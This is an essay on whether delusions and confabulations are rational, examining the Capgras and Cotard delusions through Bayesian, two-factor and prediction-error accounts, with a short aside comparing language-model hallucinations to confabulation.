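# Whether delusions and confabulations are rational or irrational beliefs, in people and in language models

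## What it means to call a delusion or a confabulation irrational

Delusions and confabulations are sincere claims, often made with great confidence, that the available evidence gives little or no support. A delusion is usually a settled conviction, for instance that an impostor has replaced one's husband. A confabulation is a memory or reason that the speaker has invented without intending to deceive anyone. Psychiatrists see delusions in schizophrenia, dementia, depression and several other disorders, and confabulation mostly in patients with memory loss or brain damage. Philosophers study both because they look like failures of reason, and because people have long disagreed about whether they are.

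The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti retells a case of delusion from a 1980 clinical report. A young woman, LT, believed that a fellow student loved her, though the two had never spoken. She explained that he sent her marriage proposals through the television, the colours of dresses and the licence plates of cars. When the student eventually spoke to her on the telephone and told her clearly that he had no intention of marrying her, LT concluded that she had been talking to somebody else.

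Bortolotti's *Psychiatric Classification and Diagnosis. Delusions and Confabulations* describes a case of confabulation from the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran. His patient FD, who had lost the use of her left arm after a stroke, said that she could clap. When the doctor asked whether she was clapping at that moment, she said that she was, although her left arm had not moved.

It is easier to call both women irrational than to say what that means, since LT could state her reasons and FD may have had no way of noticing her mistakes.

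### Defining delusion

Most discussions start from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. Its glossary defines a delusion as "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality", which the person firmly holds despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The definition excludes beliefs that the person's culture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith. The fifth edition (DSM-5, 2013) kept this wording in its glossary, but, as Sullivan-Bissett notes in *Delusion* (2024), its list of the key features of psychotic disorders describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". This second description does not require a delusion to be false, to be based on inference, or to be about external reality.

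There were good reasons to drop them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) reproduces five questions that the psychologist Max Coltheart raised about the glossary definition in 2007, and each points to a counterexample:

- A delusion can be true. A man may be certain of his wife's infidelity on no good grounds at all, and she may happen to be unfaithful.
- A delusion may not be a belief. Perhaps the person is imagining something and mistakes the imagining for a belief.
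- A delusion need not rest on an inference.
- A delusion need not concern external reality. Some people with schizophrenia report that others put thoughts into their minds.
- A whole community could share a delusion.

Sullivan-Bissett adds that nobody could refute certain delusions in practice, so it is unclear what "incontrovertible" evidence the person is supposed to be resisting.

The glossary definition is also too wide, because it covers beliefs for which nobody would send a person to a psychiatrist. Bortolotti gives the example of believing that full moons cause accidents. The belief is false, comes from a bad inference and may be defended against anyone who disagrees.

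A rougher definition remains, on which a delusion is a fixed belief, or a state much like one, that persists despite strong contrary evidence and that the person's own community finds implausible. The community clause is the least principled part, and critics fairly ask why a belief should stop being a delusion because the person's community shares it. Without the clause, though, the definition would include a good deal of ordinary religion and prejudice.

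### Defining confabulation

In the narrow sense, a confabulation is a false memory that a patient with brain damage or dementia produces without knowing that it is false. Bortolotti gives the example of a man with dementia who has forgotten that his wife died years ago and explains her absence by saying she is on a long trip abroad. FD's case does not fit this sense because her problem was not with her memory. Clinicians also classify denial of paralysis as a delusion, so the two categories overlap.

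In the broad sense, a confabulation is any sincere but ill-grounded account of the world, of oneself or of one's reasons. In 2005 the philosopher William Hirstein defined it by six conditions: a person claims something, believes it, is confident of it, has poor grounds for it, does not know that the grounds are poor, and should know. The claim need not be false or concern memory, and the person need not have brain damage. Healthy people who give mistaken explanations of their own choices therefore qualify.

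Bortolotti calls FD's belief irrational because FD should remember what the doctors told her and should see that her arm is not moving. Ramachandran's hypothesis complicates this judgment. He proposed that the left half of the brain produces stories that preserve the status quo ("my arm can move"), while the right half detects the mismatch with reality and forces a revision. If he is right, FD's brain can no longer detect the mismatch. A person with an undamaged brain would know better, but whether FD should have known better depends on whether we hold people to standards that their injuries prevent them from meeting.

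### Three kinds of rationality

Bortolotti distinguishes three kinds of rationality that a belief can lack. Epistemic rationality requires a person to form and revise beliefs as the evidence warrants. Procedural rationality requires her beliefs to be consistent and well connected with one another. Agential rationality requires her to be able to say why she believes something and to behave as if she believed it.

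Epistemic, procedural and agential rationality each have typical failures. LT took licence plates as evidence that a student loved her, which is an epistemic fault because the plates had no bearing on whether he did. Another patient said in a single conversation that her husband had died four years earlier and that he was a patient on her ward. Her fault is procedural, because the two statements cannot both be true. A man who says that the nurses want to poison him but eats the food they bring fails agentially, because he does not act on what he says he believes.

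A person can do well by one of these standards at the expense of another. When LT heard the student deny that he wanted to marry her, she resolved the conflict by deciding that the speaker was someone else. This made her beliefs more consistent, but it also gave her a second false belief that she had no evidence for. Because people can make their beliefs coherent by adding unsupported ones, a delusion isn't reasonable just because it is coherent and well defended.

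Inconsistent beliefs aren't always irrational, either. In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig mentions Gottlob Frege, whose axioms for arithmetic turned out to contradict one another. Nobody calls Frege irrational for this, because the mistake was very hard to see.

Irrational also differs from arational. A knee-jerk reflex is arational, meaning neither reasonable nor unreasonable, because reasons don't bear on reflexes. Ludwig borrows the philosopher Donald Davidson's description of irrationality as a "perturbation of reason", as opposed to its absence, so only someone who reasons can be irrational. The distinction matters for delusions because some theorists doubt that delusions are beliefs. The psychiatrist German Berrios went furthest, arguing in 1991 that they are "empty speech acts", utterances that carry no meaning. If he is right, delusions are arational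 rather than irrational.

### Forming a belief and keeping it

A false belief can be reasonable. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes an ordinary case in which someone believes a falsehood because Jones told him so, and because he correctly believes that Jones is clever and did not mean to deceive him. Jones was wrong, but it was sensible to believe him. A true belief can also be unreasonable, as when a jealous husband has no good reason to think his wife is unfaithful, but she is.

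Now suppose that Jones calls back the next day, admits the error and explains how it happened, but the listener still believes the original story. It was reasonable for the listener to form this belief, but not to keep it after the correction. Bortolotti makes the same distinction in her account of epistemic irrationality, where a belief is irrational if the person either lacked evidence for it before adopting it or fails to respond to evidence against it afterwards.

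Much of the philosophical argument about delusions concerns the difference between forming a belief rationally and keeping it rationally. The psychologist Brendan Maher defended delusions as reasonable explanations of very strange experiences, a view that another writer summed up as "false but reasonable". His critics can accept that a delusion starts this way and still ask whether it is rational to keep it for months while family and doctors supply evidence against it.

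### The rationality constraint

Some philosophers hold that something must be at least minimally rational to have beliefs at all. This thesis is called the rationality constraint.

Davidson reached it by asking how anyone could interpret a stranger from behaviour alone, with no dictionary and no shared culture. The interpreter has to work out both what the stranger's words mean and what he believes, and each depends on the other. If the stranger utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may well mean that it is raining, but only if he notices the rain and believes what he sees. If he could believe anything at all, any translation would fit. So the interpreter has to assume that the stranger is largely consistent and largely right about his surroundings. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson held that without it, the interpreter could not find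 any meaning or belief in the stranger at all.

Ludwig supports the thesis by arguing that we would not credit someone with the belief that there is a gun in the desk drawer unless we also took her to believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and that desks are solid. If she lacks enough of these beliefs, it becomes unclear what she believes about the drawer, and if she lacks still more, whether she believes anything.

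Dennett reached a similar view by considering how we predict behaviour. In his "intentional stance", we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as needed. Dennett counts anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively as a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He applied the method to chess computers and even to thermostats. Davidson, by contrast, argued that a creature without language has no thoughts at all. The two agree about severe irrationality, however. Dennett wrote in 1987 that where rationality fails, the cases "defy description in ordinary terms of belief and desire".

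Ludwig reads the constraint as allowing quite a lot of irrationality. He discusses an experiment in which students see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right cards to turn over are E and 4, but many students choose E and 5. The experimenters could identify this mistake only because they already assumed that the students understood the instructions and were trying to follow them, so the mistake does not show that the students lack beliefs.

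The same reasoning allows an otherwise sensible person to have one bizarre belief. Delusions therefore threaten the constraint only when the disorder spreads through so much of a person's thinking that little background of good sense remains, or when a philosopher applies the constraint to each belief separately. Bortolotti (2005) argues in *Delusions and the Background of Rationality* that some people with delusions lack the background Davidson required but still have beliefs.

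### Four questions, and who answers them how

"Is it rational?" is too coarse a question to put to any of these cases. It breaks up into four:

- Is there a belief? If there is none, the remaining questions lapse or need rewording.
- Was it reasonable to form, given the evidence and experience the person had at the time?
- Is it reasonable to keep, given what the person has learned since?
- Does it fit the person's other beliefs and actions?

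The answers to the four questions are largely independent, and most of the main positions address only one or two of them. Empiricists such as Maher hold that delusions arise from abnormal experience, and in many versions of this view the delusion is a reasonable response to that experience. Two-factor theorists such as Coltheart reply that the experience is not enough and that the person must also have a fault or bias in how they evaluate beliefs. John Campbell, a rationalist, reverses the empiricists' order. He holds that a delusion is a disturbance in a fundamental belief, which then shapes experience and meaning.

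Doxasticists hold that delusions are beliefs. Bortolotti (2011) argues in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* that everyday beliefs are also badly integrated, poorly supported and hard to change, so delusions differ from them in degree. Gregory Currie holds that delusions are imaginings that people mistake for beliefs, while Eric Schwitzgebel holds that people with delusions are somewhere between believing and not believing them. Bortolotti has also proposed that some delusions are "epistemically innocent", meaning that they are irrational but bring the person an epistemic benefit not otherwise available.

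Not all doxasticists accept her view that the difference is one of degree. *Delusion and Rationality* treats delusions as beliefs, but abnormally irrational ones by standards of both evidence and coherence. *Delusion and the norms of rationality* characterizes delusion by a breakdown in the systems that fix belief rather than by irrationality. If that is correct, a belief could be a delusion without being especially irrational, and calling a belief irrational would be a separate judgment from calling the person ill. The two judgments should probably be separate in any case, since many healthy people hold irrational beliefs, such as superstitions about full moons.

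### How a language model produces text

Similar questions arise about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers usually train the model further, on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it replies like an assistant.

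Some of the resulting statements are fluent but false or unsupported. AI researchers call these hallucinations, though confabulation would be the closer clinical term, since the error lies in what the program states and need not involve anything like perception.

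## Capgras delusion: a belief formed to explain a strange experience

The Capgras delusion is the belief that a double has replaced someone close, most often a spouse or parent. It is named after the psychiatrist Joseph Capgras, who with a colleague described a woman called Mme M. in 1923. She was convinced that doubles had replaced her husband, children and neighbours, and that new doubles kept replacing the old ones, eighty times in her husband's case.

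The delusion often accompanies schizophrenia, but a head injury can also cause it. Ellis and Lewis (2001) mention a British teacher, Alan Davies, who came out of a car crash believing that it had killed his wife Christine and that the woman living with him was an impostor. He felt uncomfortable with her, and he successfully sued the other driver for the distress.

Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997) studied a similar patient more closely in *Capgras syndrome*. DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian man, had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. He recovered his speech and intelligence, and a short test of his mental state found no obvious problem. But he believed that his father was an impostor and, less firmly, that his mother was too. "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father, Doctor," he said. When the researchers asked why anyone would pretend to be his father, DS agreed that this was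 surprising and suggested that his father might have hired the man to look after him and pay his bills. He had no doubts about either parent when he spoke to them on the telephone.

DS noticed that his belief was odd and tried to make sense of it. This is why many philosophers have used the Capgras delusion to argue that deluded people reason normally from abnormal evidence.

### A familiar face without the feeling

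The standard explanation grew out of research on prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise familiar faces that usually results from damage to the temporal lobes. Some people with prosopagnosia still sweat slightly more when they see a photograph of someone they know than when they see one of a stranger, so their brains evidently still distinguish familiar faces from unfamiliar ones.

In 1990 Ellis and Young, in *Accounting for Delusional Misidentifications*, suggested that the Capgras delusion might be the mirror image of this. Their model, applied to a man and his wife, runs as follows:

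1. He sees his wife and identifies her face correctly, so he can tell that she looks exactly like his wife.
2. Normally a separate process would produce an emotional response to a face that matters to him. Damage has interrupted this process.
3. He is left with a face that looks right and none of the response that has always come with it.
4. He looks for a way to reconcile the two, and concludes that the woman is a double.

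Ellis and Young called the last step "some sort of rationalization strategy". They expected its result to vary with the technology of the day, so that one patient might report an impostor and another a robot.

Researchers can test the model with two electrodes on a person's fingers. Even a slight emotional reaction makes people sweat, which raises the conductance of their skin within one to five seconds. Most people react more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. If the model is right, people with the Capgras delusion should not, even though they can identify the familiar faces.

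In *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997) tested five people with the delusion, five psychiatric patients without it and five members of the public. Both comparison groups reacted more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras group did not. The Capgras patients reacted to a repeated loud tone much as the healthy group did, so their nervous systems had not stopped responding to everything.

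Hirstein and Ramachandran tested DS in three sessions and compared him with six college students. The photographs showed his family, famous people such as Bill Clinton and Albert Einstein, and strangers. All six students reacted more strongly on average to the familiar faces, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. DS showed no significant difference in any session. In the first, his average response was 0.12 microsiemens (the unit of conductance) for familiar faces and 0.03 for strangers. This looks like the normal pattern, but with only fifteen photographs the difference could easily have been chance. In the third, his average response was higher for strangers (0.72) than for familiar faces (0.46).

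Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2010), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, count four studies with the same result and call the evidence very strong. The results are consistent, but three of the studies had only seven patients in total: the original five, DS, and a psychiatric patient known as BP.

DS's results are hard to reconcile with the reverse explanation, that a man stops reacting to his wife because he already thinks she is an impostor. The familiar photographs DS saw included celebrities, whom he did not regard as impostors. His telephone calls also count against it, since he thought his parents were impostors only when he could see them. *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices* (Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, 2001) reported a patient whose delusion concerned voices and who reacted normally to familiar faces but not to familiar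 voices. In both patients the delusion was confined to one sense, as we would expect if a missing response causes it.

The model does not explain everything DS said. When he looked at photographs of one woman, he said they showed several different women. He also said that a picture of himself with a moustache was of "another DS", and he sometimes spoke of two Panamas. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that without the emotional response he could not link his separate memories of one person, and so stored them as memories of different people. If so, his strange experience involved more than a missing emotional response.

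### Maher's argument, and two ways to read it

Brendan Maher defended delusions as reasonable explanations in 1974, well before anyone measured these responses. A delusion, he wrote, is "a hypothesis designed to explain unusual perceptual phenomena", and the patient arrives at it the same way scientists and everyone else arrive at explanations. One of his examples was a patient who kept hearing a crackling sound in the wall.

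The step from the experience to the delusion is more or less reasonable depending on what the experience is like. Maher's followers have described the experience in two ways, and Garry Young presents both in *Amending the revisionist model*.

On the explanation account, the experience itself has fairly little content. The man sees a woman who looks like his wife and feels that something is missing or wrong. He concludes that she is an impostor because that would explain the feeling. But other conclusions would explain it too. Hirstein and Ramachandran ask why the patient doesn't simply conclude that he no longer feels any warmth towards his father. The accident offers an obvious reason for the change, so a man who instead concludes that he is seeing an impostor seems to have reasoned badly.

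On the endorsement account, the experience is much richer. The woman already looks to him like somebody who is not his wife, and he believes what he sees, as people generally do. Forming the belief then takes very little reasoning, so there is much less reason to accuse him of reasoning badly. But an impostor may look exactly like his wife, so it is unclear what in the visual experience could literally represent the woman as an impostor. *Strange Beliefs*, a thesis on how delusions form, proposes that the patient perceives the loved one metaphorically as an impostor and then takes the metaphor literally. This makes the content of the experience easier to understand, but it means that the patient has made a mistake after all, by misreading his own experience.

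Each account therefore has to explain where the idea of an impostor comes from. Either the patient adds it by reasoning, and we can ask whether he reasoned well, or it is already part of the experience, and we need to explain how it got there. John Campbell's attack on empiricism, which belongs with the discussion of the Cotard delusion, starts from how little anyone could learn from a lack of feeling alone.

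Coltheart and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by both accounts, that the man experiences the missing response. People are not aware of their autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating and heart rate, so the missing response is abnormal data that he never experiences. His brain unconsciously registers the mismatch and settles on an explanation for it, and the first thing he is aware of is the thought "That isn't my wife". On this view, the delusion causes the sense of living with a stranger rather than resulting from it.

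*On abductive inference and delusional belief* questions whether so much unconscious processing can explain what patients report, and argues that conscious experience still plays a part. The dispute matters for rationality because, if the whole inference is unconscious, the man never had a reason he could state, and he fails at what Bortolotti calls agential rationality even if his brain calculated faultlessly. Unconscious inference would also explain why patients who try to justify the belief so often confabulate, pointing to small differences between the wife and the "stranger" that do not exist.

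### Patients who lose the response and keep their spouses

The main objection to Maher is based on people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (Tranel and Damasio, 1995) describes four such patients. They recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responded no more to those faces than to strangers' faces. People with the Capgras delusion show the same pattern, yet none of these patients had the delusion. In 2008 Tranel confirmed to Coltheart that they still correctly identified their spouses and other relatives.

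If a missing response were enough to produce the delusion, these four people should have had it. Coltheart and colleagues make the same argument about six other delusions. For example, some stroke patients insist that their paralysed left arm belongs to someone else, but many people with a paralysed left arm know it is their own.

Two-factor theorists conclude that the delusion needs a second fault. The first factor, here the missing response, explains why the person thinks of an impostor rather than, say, a poisoner. The second explains why he accepts the thought or cannot get rid of it. Hirstein and Ramachandran had already suggested something similar, that DS had a second lesion in the right hemisphere, in the mechanism that Ramachandran thinks checks our stories against reality.

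The argument depends on the ventromedial patients having the same abnormality as the Capgras patients, and a skin test cannot establish that. Ellis and Lewis point out that the damage might lie further along the pathway. The patients may still feel the usual warmth when they see their wives, but the signal may be interrupted before it reaches the sweat glands. In that case they would have no strange experience to explain. Tranel's group thought that the ventromedial area triggers the skin response, which gives this suggestion some support because it would place the damage late in the pathway.

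Recent defenders of a single factor use this gap. Marga Reimer argued in 2009 that the impostor hypothesis looks much less preposterous once we appreciate how strange the Capgras experience is. Paul Noordhof and Ema Sullivan-Bissett go further. They argue that even if two people have the same strange experience and only one becomes deluded, the deluded one need not have a second disorder, since healthy people also differ in how readily they accept odd explanations. Sullivan-Bissett compares deluded people with people who believe that aliens have abducted them. Many of the latter have had sleep paralysis, in which a person wakes unable to move and may sense an intruder in the room. Most people who have sleep paralysis never come to believe they were abducted, but nobody thinks that those who do must have a damaged belief system.

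This reply shows that the ventromedial patients do not prove the two-factor theory, but it also means giving up part of Maher's position. If ordinary credulity explains why one person has the delusion and another does not, the delusion is as irrational as ordinary credulity. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett accept this and deny only that the irrationality is a symptom of anything.

### How likely is an impostor?

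Both sides say that the patient infers the best explanation of his evidence, which philosophers call abductive inference. Coltheart and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to try to check whether he does this correctly. The theorem is a rule of probability for calculating how much new evidence should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis.

Take two hypotheses, that the woman is a stranger and that she is the man's wife. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

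posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely the man thinks it is, before he sees the woman, that she is a stranger rather than his wife. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two hypotheses explain the evidence, by dividing the probability of a missing response if she is a stranger by its probability if she is his wife. The posterior odds are how likely he should think it is, after he sees her, that she is a stranger rather than his wife.

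Coltheart and colleagues suppose that the response would be missing 999 times in 1,000 with a stranger and once in 1,000 with his wife, which gives a likelihood ratio of 999 in favour of the stranger. They also suppose a prior probability of 1 in 100 that the woman is a stranger, or odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by 999 gives 999 to 99, or about 10 to 1 that she is a stranger, so on these figures a perfect reasoner would believe she is an impostor.

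The figures are illustrations, and the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. In *Delusional Inference* (2012), McKay observes that a man who saw his wife once a day, with a prior of 1 in 100, would expect to meet an impostor more than three times a year. He tries 0.00027 instead, or about one impostor every ten years, which is still generous. The table keeps the same likelihoods and adds a prior that seems closer to what most husbands would accept.

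| Prior odds of a stranger | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds of a stranger | Probability of a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 999 | about 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| about 1 to 3,700 | 999 | about 1 to 3.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 999 | about 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 |

With McKay's prior, a good reasoner keeps believing that the woman is his wife, though he might feel uneasy. If the prior probability of an impostor is one in a million, he should hardly consider the possibility.

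A defender of the first calculation can answer that the likelihood ratio might be much larger too. To overcome odds of a million to one, however, the man would have to think there was less than one chance in a million of failing to react to his real wife. Anyone who knows that exhaustion, illness and head injuries can dull emotional reactions is unlikely to think that. If a doctor tells him that his brain no longer produces the response, he should expect not to have it even when he sees his real wife. The likelihood ratio then falls towards 1, and the missing response provides almost no evidence for an impostor.

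### Forming the belief and keeping it

Coltheart and colleagues agree with Maher that the initial belief is a perfectly rational response to very abnormal data. But they think keeping the belief is irrational, because the man later learns a good deal that counts against it. Friends and family tell him that the woman is his wife. She wears a ring with his wife's initials in it and knows things about his past that only his wife could know.

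They also give this later evidence a sample probability of 1 in 100 if she is a stranger and 90 in 100 if she is his wife, so the likelihood ratio is 90 to 1 for his wife. If the man starts from the earlier result of about 10 to 1 for a stranger, the new evidence should bring him to about 9 to 1 for his wife. Coltheart and colleagues instead use a man who starts at 99 to 1 for a stranger. The same evidence would leave him almost undecided, and a second, independent piece of equal strength would convince him that she is his wife. So even if a man reasoned his way into the delusion, further evidence should soon lead him to give it up.

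They conjecture that this is what happens to ventromedial patients, who briefly believe in the impostor and then drop the idea. Capgras patients keep believing it because they refuse to accept the evidence. The suspected cause is damage to the right frontal lobe, which many studies of deluded patients have reported.

McKay raises three objections to this account besides the unrealistic prior. First, nobody has ever found a ventromedial patient who believed in the impostor even briefly. Second, the two faults would have to occur in a particular order. A man who could not take in new evidence could not take in the missing response either, so the second fault has to occur after he forms the belief but before his family have had time to talk him out of it. Third, somebody with such a fault should be unable to revise any of his beliefs, but deluded people can revise some of theirs.

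Coltheart and colleagues partly answer the last point by arguing that the fault weakens belief revision without abolishing it. They cite a stroke patient, AR, who believed that her paralysed left arm was her mother's. When doctors poured ice water into her left ear, a routine balance test that also activates the right side of the brain, she acknowledged the arm as her own. Two hours later the delusion was back. A weakened system might cope with passing odd thoughts but still fail when the expected response is missing every time a man sees his wife.

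DS also shows that a deluded person can accept testimony, at least when it fits the delusion. His father once told him that the impostor had gone to China and that he, the real father, had returned. DS then called him his father and explained that the other man had looked very similar. A week later he said that the impostor was back. DS had evidently believed his father and changed his mind, so he was not closed to all new evidence, but he did not question whether there had ever been an impostor.

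### A bias from the start

McKay places the irrationality earlier, in how the patient forms the belief. In his view, the patient pays too little attention to how improbable an impostor was to begin with. The idea comes from *Delusions and brain injury* (Stone and Young, 1997), which held that forming beliefs well requires a balance between keeping existing beliefs and accommodating new observations, and that Capgras patients lean too far towards accommodating observations. McKay calls this a bias towards explanatory adequacy. The patient accepts whichever hypothesis best explains the striking evidence, almost regardless of its prior probability.

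He represents the strength of the bias with a number, x. At x = 0 the person follows Bayes' theorem. As x approaches 1, the person comes closer to treating all the hypotheses as equally probable beforehand. With two hypotheses, the formula replaces the prior probability P with (1 − x)P + x/2. If x is only 0.02, the prior of 0.00027 becomes about 0.0103. The likelihoods stay the same, and the probability of the stranger hypothesis rises from 0.21 to 0.91.

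This result matches the first calculation because the bias has raised the man's working prior to almost exactly the 1 in 100 that McKay found incredible. The two accounts therefore use nearly the same calculation but disagree about what the 1 in 100 represents. Coltheart and colleagues take it to be the man's starting opinion and so consider the inference rational, while McKay takes it to be a distortion of a much more sensible opinion and so considers the inference irrational. McKay has the better case, since these patients presumably did not expect impostors several times a year before the injury.

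His account also fits the ventromedial patients without any conjecture. They lack the response but don't have the bias, so they never believe in an impostor, and the order in which the two faults occur no longer matters.

McKay has more trouble explaining why the man keeps the belief. Someone who gives too little weight to his prior beliefs should also be easy to talk out of the delusion, because his belief in the impostor soon becomes a prior belief itself. If the biased man starts with a probability of 0.91 that his wife is an impostor, and his relatives' testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 90, the formula lowers that probability to about 0.09. McKay notes, against his opponents, that the man's response to his wife is still missing while the relatives are talking. That is true, but the man has already counted this evidence. To stay deluded, he would have to count it again each time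 he saw his wife, as though it were new. People may well do this, but it is a separate mistake that doesn't follow from giving too little weight to prior beliefs.

Martin Davies and Andy Egan, who analysed these models in 2013, ask separately what prompts the thought of an impostor, why the person comes to believe it and why the belief lasts. Different kinds of damage could prompt the same thought in different patients, so finding the damage would not be enough to settle whether anyone had reasoned badly. Davies and Egan also question how unified a person's beliefs are. The Bayesian calculation assumes that a person has a single set of opinions and that every piece of evidence bears on all of them. But people keep some beliefs separate from others. A man might understand the doctor's explanation and never apply it to his belief about his wife, which would be a procedural fault in Bortolotti's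 sense.

In *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities*, Parrott considers which explanations a person treats as possible before weighing their probabilities. Most people whose partner suddenly felt unfamiliar would not consider it possible that the partner was an impostor. Parrott suggests that Capgras patients count more things as possible, given what they know, than other people do. If he is right, weighing the probabilities accurately would not make the patient reasonable, because the patient should not have counted an impostor as a possible explanation.

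### Prediction errors

All of these theories treat having evidence and drawing a conclusion from it as separate steps. Other researchers, including Philip Corlett, Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith, doubt that the two can be separated so neatly. Their theory concerns prediction errors, the differences between what the brain predicts and the signals it receives. A prediction error normally marks something worth learning from. If the brain produces prediction errors when nothing significant has happened, trivial events will seem important, and the person will revise his beliefs to account for them.

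Corlett and colleagues tested this in 2007 by teaching people which foods caused allergic reactions in an imaginary patient and then breaking the pattern. In healthy people, a region of the right prefrontal cortex was more active when the outcome was surprising than when it was expected. In patients with delusions, the region responded about equally to both, and the more severe the delusions, the smaller the difference. In 2010 Corlett and two colleagues reported that the drug ketamine had induced the Capgras delusion in a healthy person, which suggests that a temporary chemical disturbance can be enough to cause it.

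Hohwy, who defends a similar approach, treats both perception and belief as inferences that combine evidence with prior probabilities, given an expectation of how uncertain things are. That expectation gives the theory an account of rationality that the others lack. A person should rely heavily on evidence he has reason to think is precise and discount evidence that is probably noise. If his brain treats noise as precise, he may revise his beliefs by the correct rule and still end up with a delusion, because he gives the evidence the wrong weight. He did not choose that weight and cannot inspect it.

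McKay thinks this could be the mechanism behind the bias he proposes. The missing response generates a prediction error, and the second factor amplifies it. Prediction-error theorists usually prefer a single factor, but then it is difficult to explain why DS had so few odd beliefs apart from those about doubles. A general disturbance of learning should have unsettled his beliefs about many subjects. The theory seems better suited to schizophrenia, where delusions often do spread that widely.

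### Where each theory puts the mistake

| Account | What is abnormal | Forming the belief | Keeping the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maher | The experience | Reasonable | No worse than ordinary reasoning |
| Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett | The experience | Irrational, if at all, in an ordinary way | The same |
| Coltheart and colleagues | The data, then the response to new evidence | Reasonable | Irrational |
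| McKay | The data and the weight given to prior probability | Irrational | Irrational |
| Parrott | What the person counts as possible | Irrational, even if he calculates correctly | Irrational for the same reason |
| Prediction-error theorists | The weight given to surprising signals | A correct rule may be working on bad signals | The same, while the bad signals continue |

Some of these disagreements can be tested. Coltheart and colleagues suggest showing patients their spouses immediately after a brain injury. If people with ventromedial damage took their spouses for strangers for an hour or a day and then recovered, this would be good evidence that the belief is a natural first response and that only its persistence needs a second fault to explain it. If they never did, McKay's account would look more plausible, but so would Ellis and Lewis's suggestion that these patients still feel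 the usual warmth. To distinguish between those two explanations, researchers would also have to ask the patients how it feels to look at the people they love.

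## Cotard delusion: reasoning from the belief that one is dead

In the Capgras delusion, a missing emotional response at least gives the patient some reason to think something is wrong with his wife. The Cotard delusion is harder to explain this way, because no experience seems to give a living person a reason to think she is dead.

The French neurologist Jules Cotard described the condition in 1880. His patient said she had no soul, was only a decomposing body with no need to eat, and would exist forever unless someone burned her. The delusion often accompanies severe depression. Some patients say they have lost their blood or their organs, and others say they have died. Discover's *The Rare Walking Corpse Syndrome* mentions a 2018 study of twelve patients, in which eight believed they had died and four believed they were dying.

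The psychologists Andrew Young and Kate Leafhead interviewed a patient known as JK for a 1996 study of the delusion. When she was most ill, JK said that she was dead. They asked whether she could feel her heart beat, feel hot or cold, and tell when her bladder was full, and she said she could. When they suggested that this was evidence that she was alive, JK answered that the feelings clearly weren't evidence of being alive, since she had them even though she was dead. She accepted that this was difficult for other people to grasp. She also agreed that Young and Leafhead would not feel their hearts beat if they were dead, but said that her case was unique.

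JK could follow objections and give replies that were consistent with one another, but it is much less clear what she believed.

### Jaspers on what nobody can understand

The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers argued in his *General Psychopathology* of 1913 that some delusions cannot be understood, even if they can be explained. We explain a mental state by finding its cause, such as a brain injury. We understand it when we see from the person's own point of view how it arises from her other thoughts and feelings, as when we see why someone who feels guilty expects punishment.

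As Thornton notes in *Why the idea of framework propositions cannot contribute to an understanding of delusions* (2008), Jaspers applied the claim only to what he called primary delusions. Secondary delusions develop understandably out of moods and events, such as guilt or humiliation, but Jaspers thought empathy could not help us understand primary ones. His standard example of a primary delusion was the belief that someone else's thoughts are occurring in one's own mind.

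By this test, many cases of the Cotard delusion are probably secondary. If a deeply depressed woman feels empty and worthless, and later says that she is dead, other people can at least partly understand how she came to say it. But we can understand where a belief came from without knowing what the belief is. Thornton gives the example of a person who claims to have a nuclear power station inside him, but who knows how big power stations and people are. He doesn't accept what anyone would have to accept to believe this, so it is hard to say that he believes it. JK's case raises the same problem, because she said she was dead but did not think her heart had stopped.

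Jaspers's position also has an internal difficulty, because he thought we know other minds through empathy, yet held that primary delusions are states of mind that empathy cannot reach. The philosopher Naomi Eilan wrote in 2000 that a theory of delusion has to "solve simultaneously for understanding and utter strangeness". Jaspers had accounted for the strangeness, and John Campbell tried to account for the understanding as well.

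### Campbell's argument against strange experience

In *Rationality, Meaning, and the Analysis of Delusion* (2001), Campbell starts from the rationality constraint, under which there must be some way of seeing JK as rational if she has beliefs at all. He then asks where her rationality could lie.

Maher held that the patient responds reasonably to an abnormal experience. Campbell thinks the experience gives too little support for the belief. A man who feels nothing when he looks at his wife has learned something about his feelings, but nothing about who she is. The gap between experience and belief is even wider in the Cotard delusion. Ohlhorst explains in *Rationalism* that nobody could ever have evidence of her own death, because a dead person has no beliefs and no evidence. A reasonable person who had a deeply unsettling experience would conclude that she was ill.

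This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that death ends thought. Many people believe in an afterlife, and they can suppose without contradiction that they might die and then notice it. Andrew Young and colleagues described a man who had received treatment in Edinburgh after a motorcycle accident. When his mother took him to South Africa, he became convinced that he had died and gone to hell, and he took the heat as confirmation. He reasoned badly, since the South African climate was a much more likely explanation, but he did not contradict himself.

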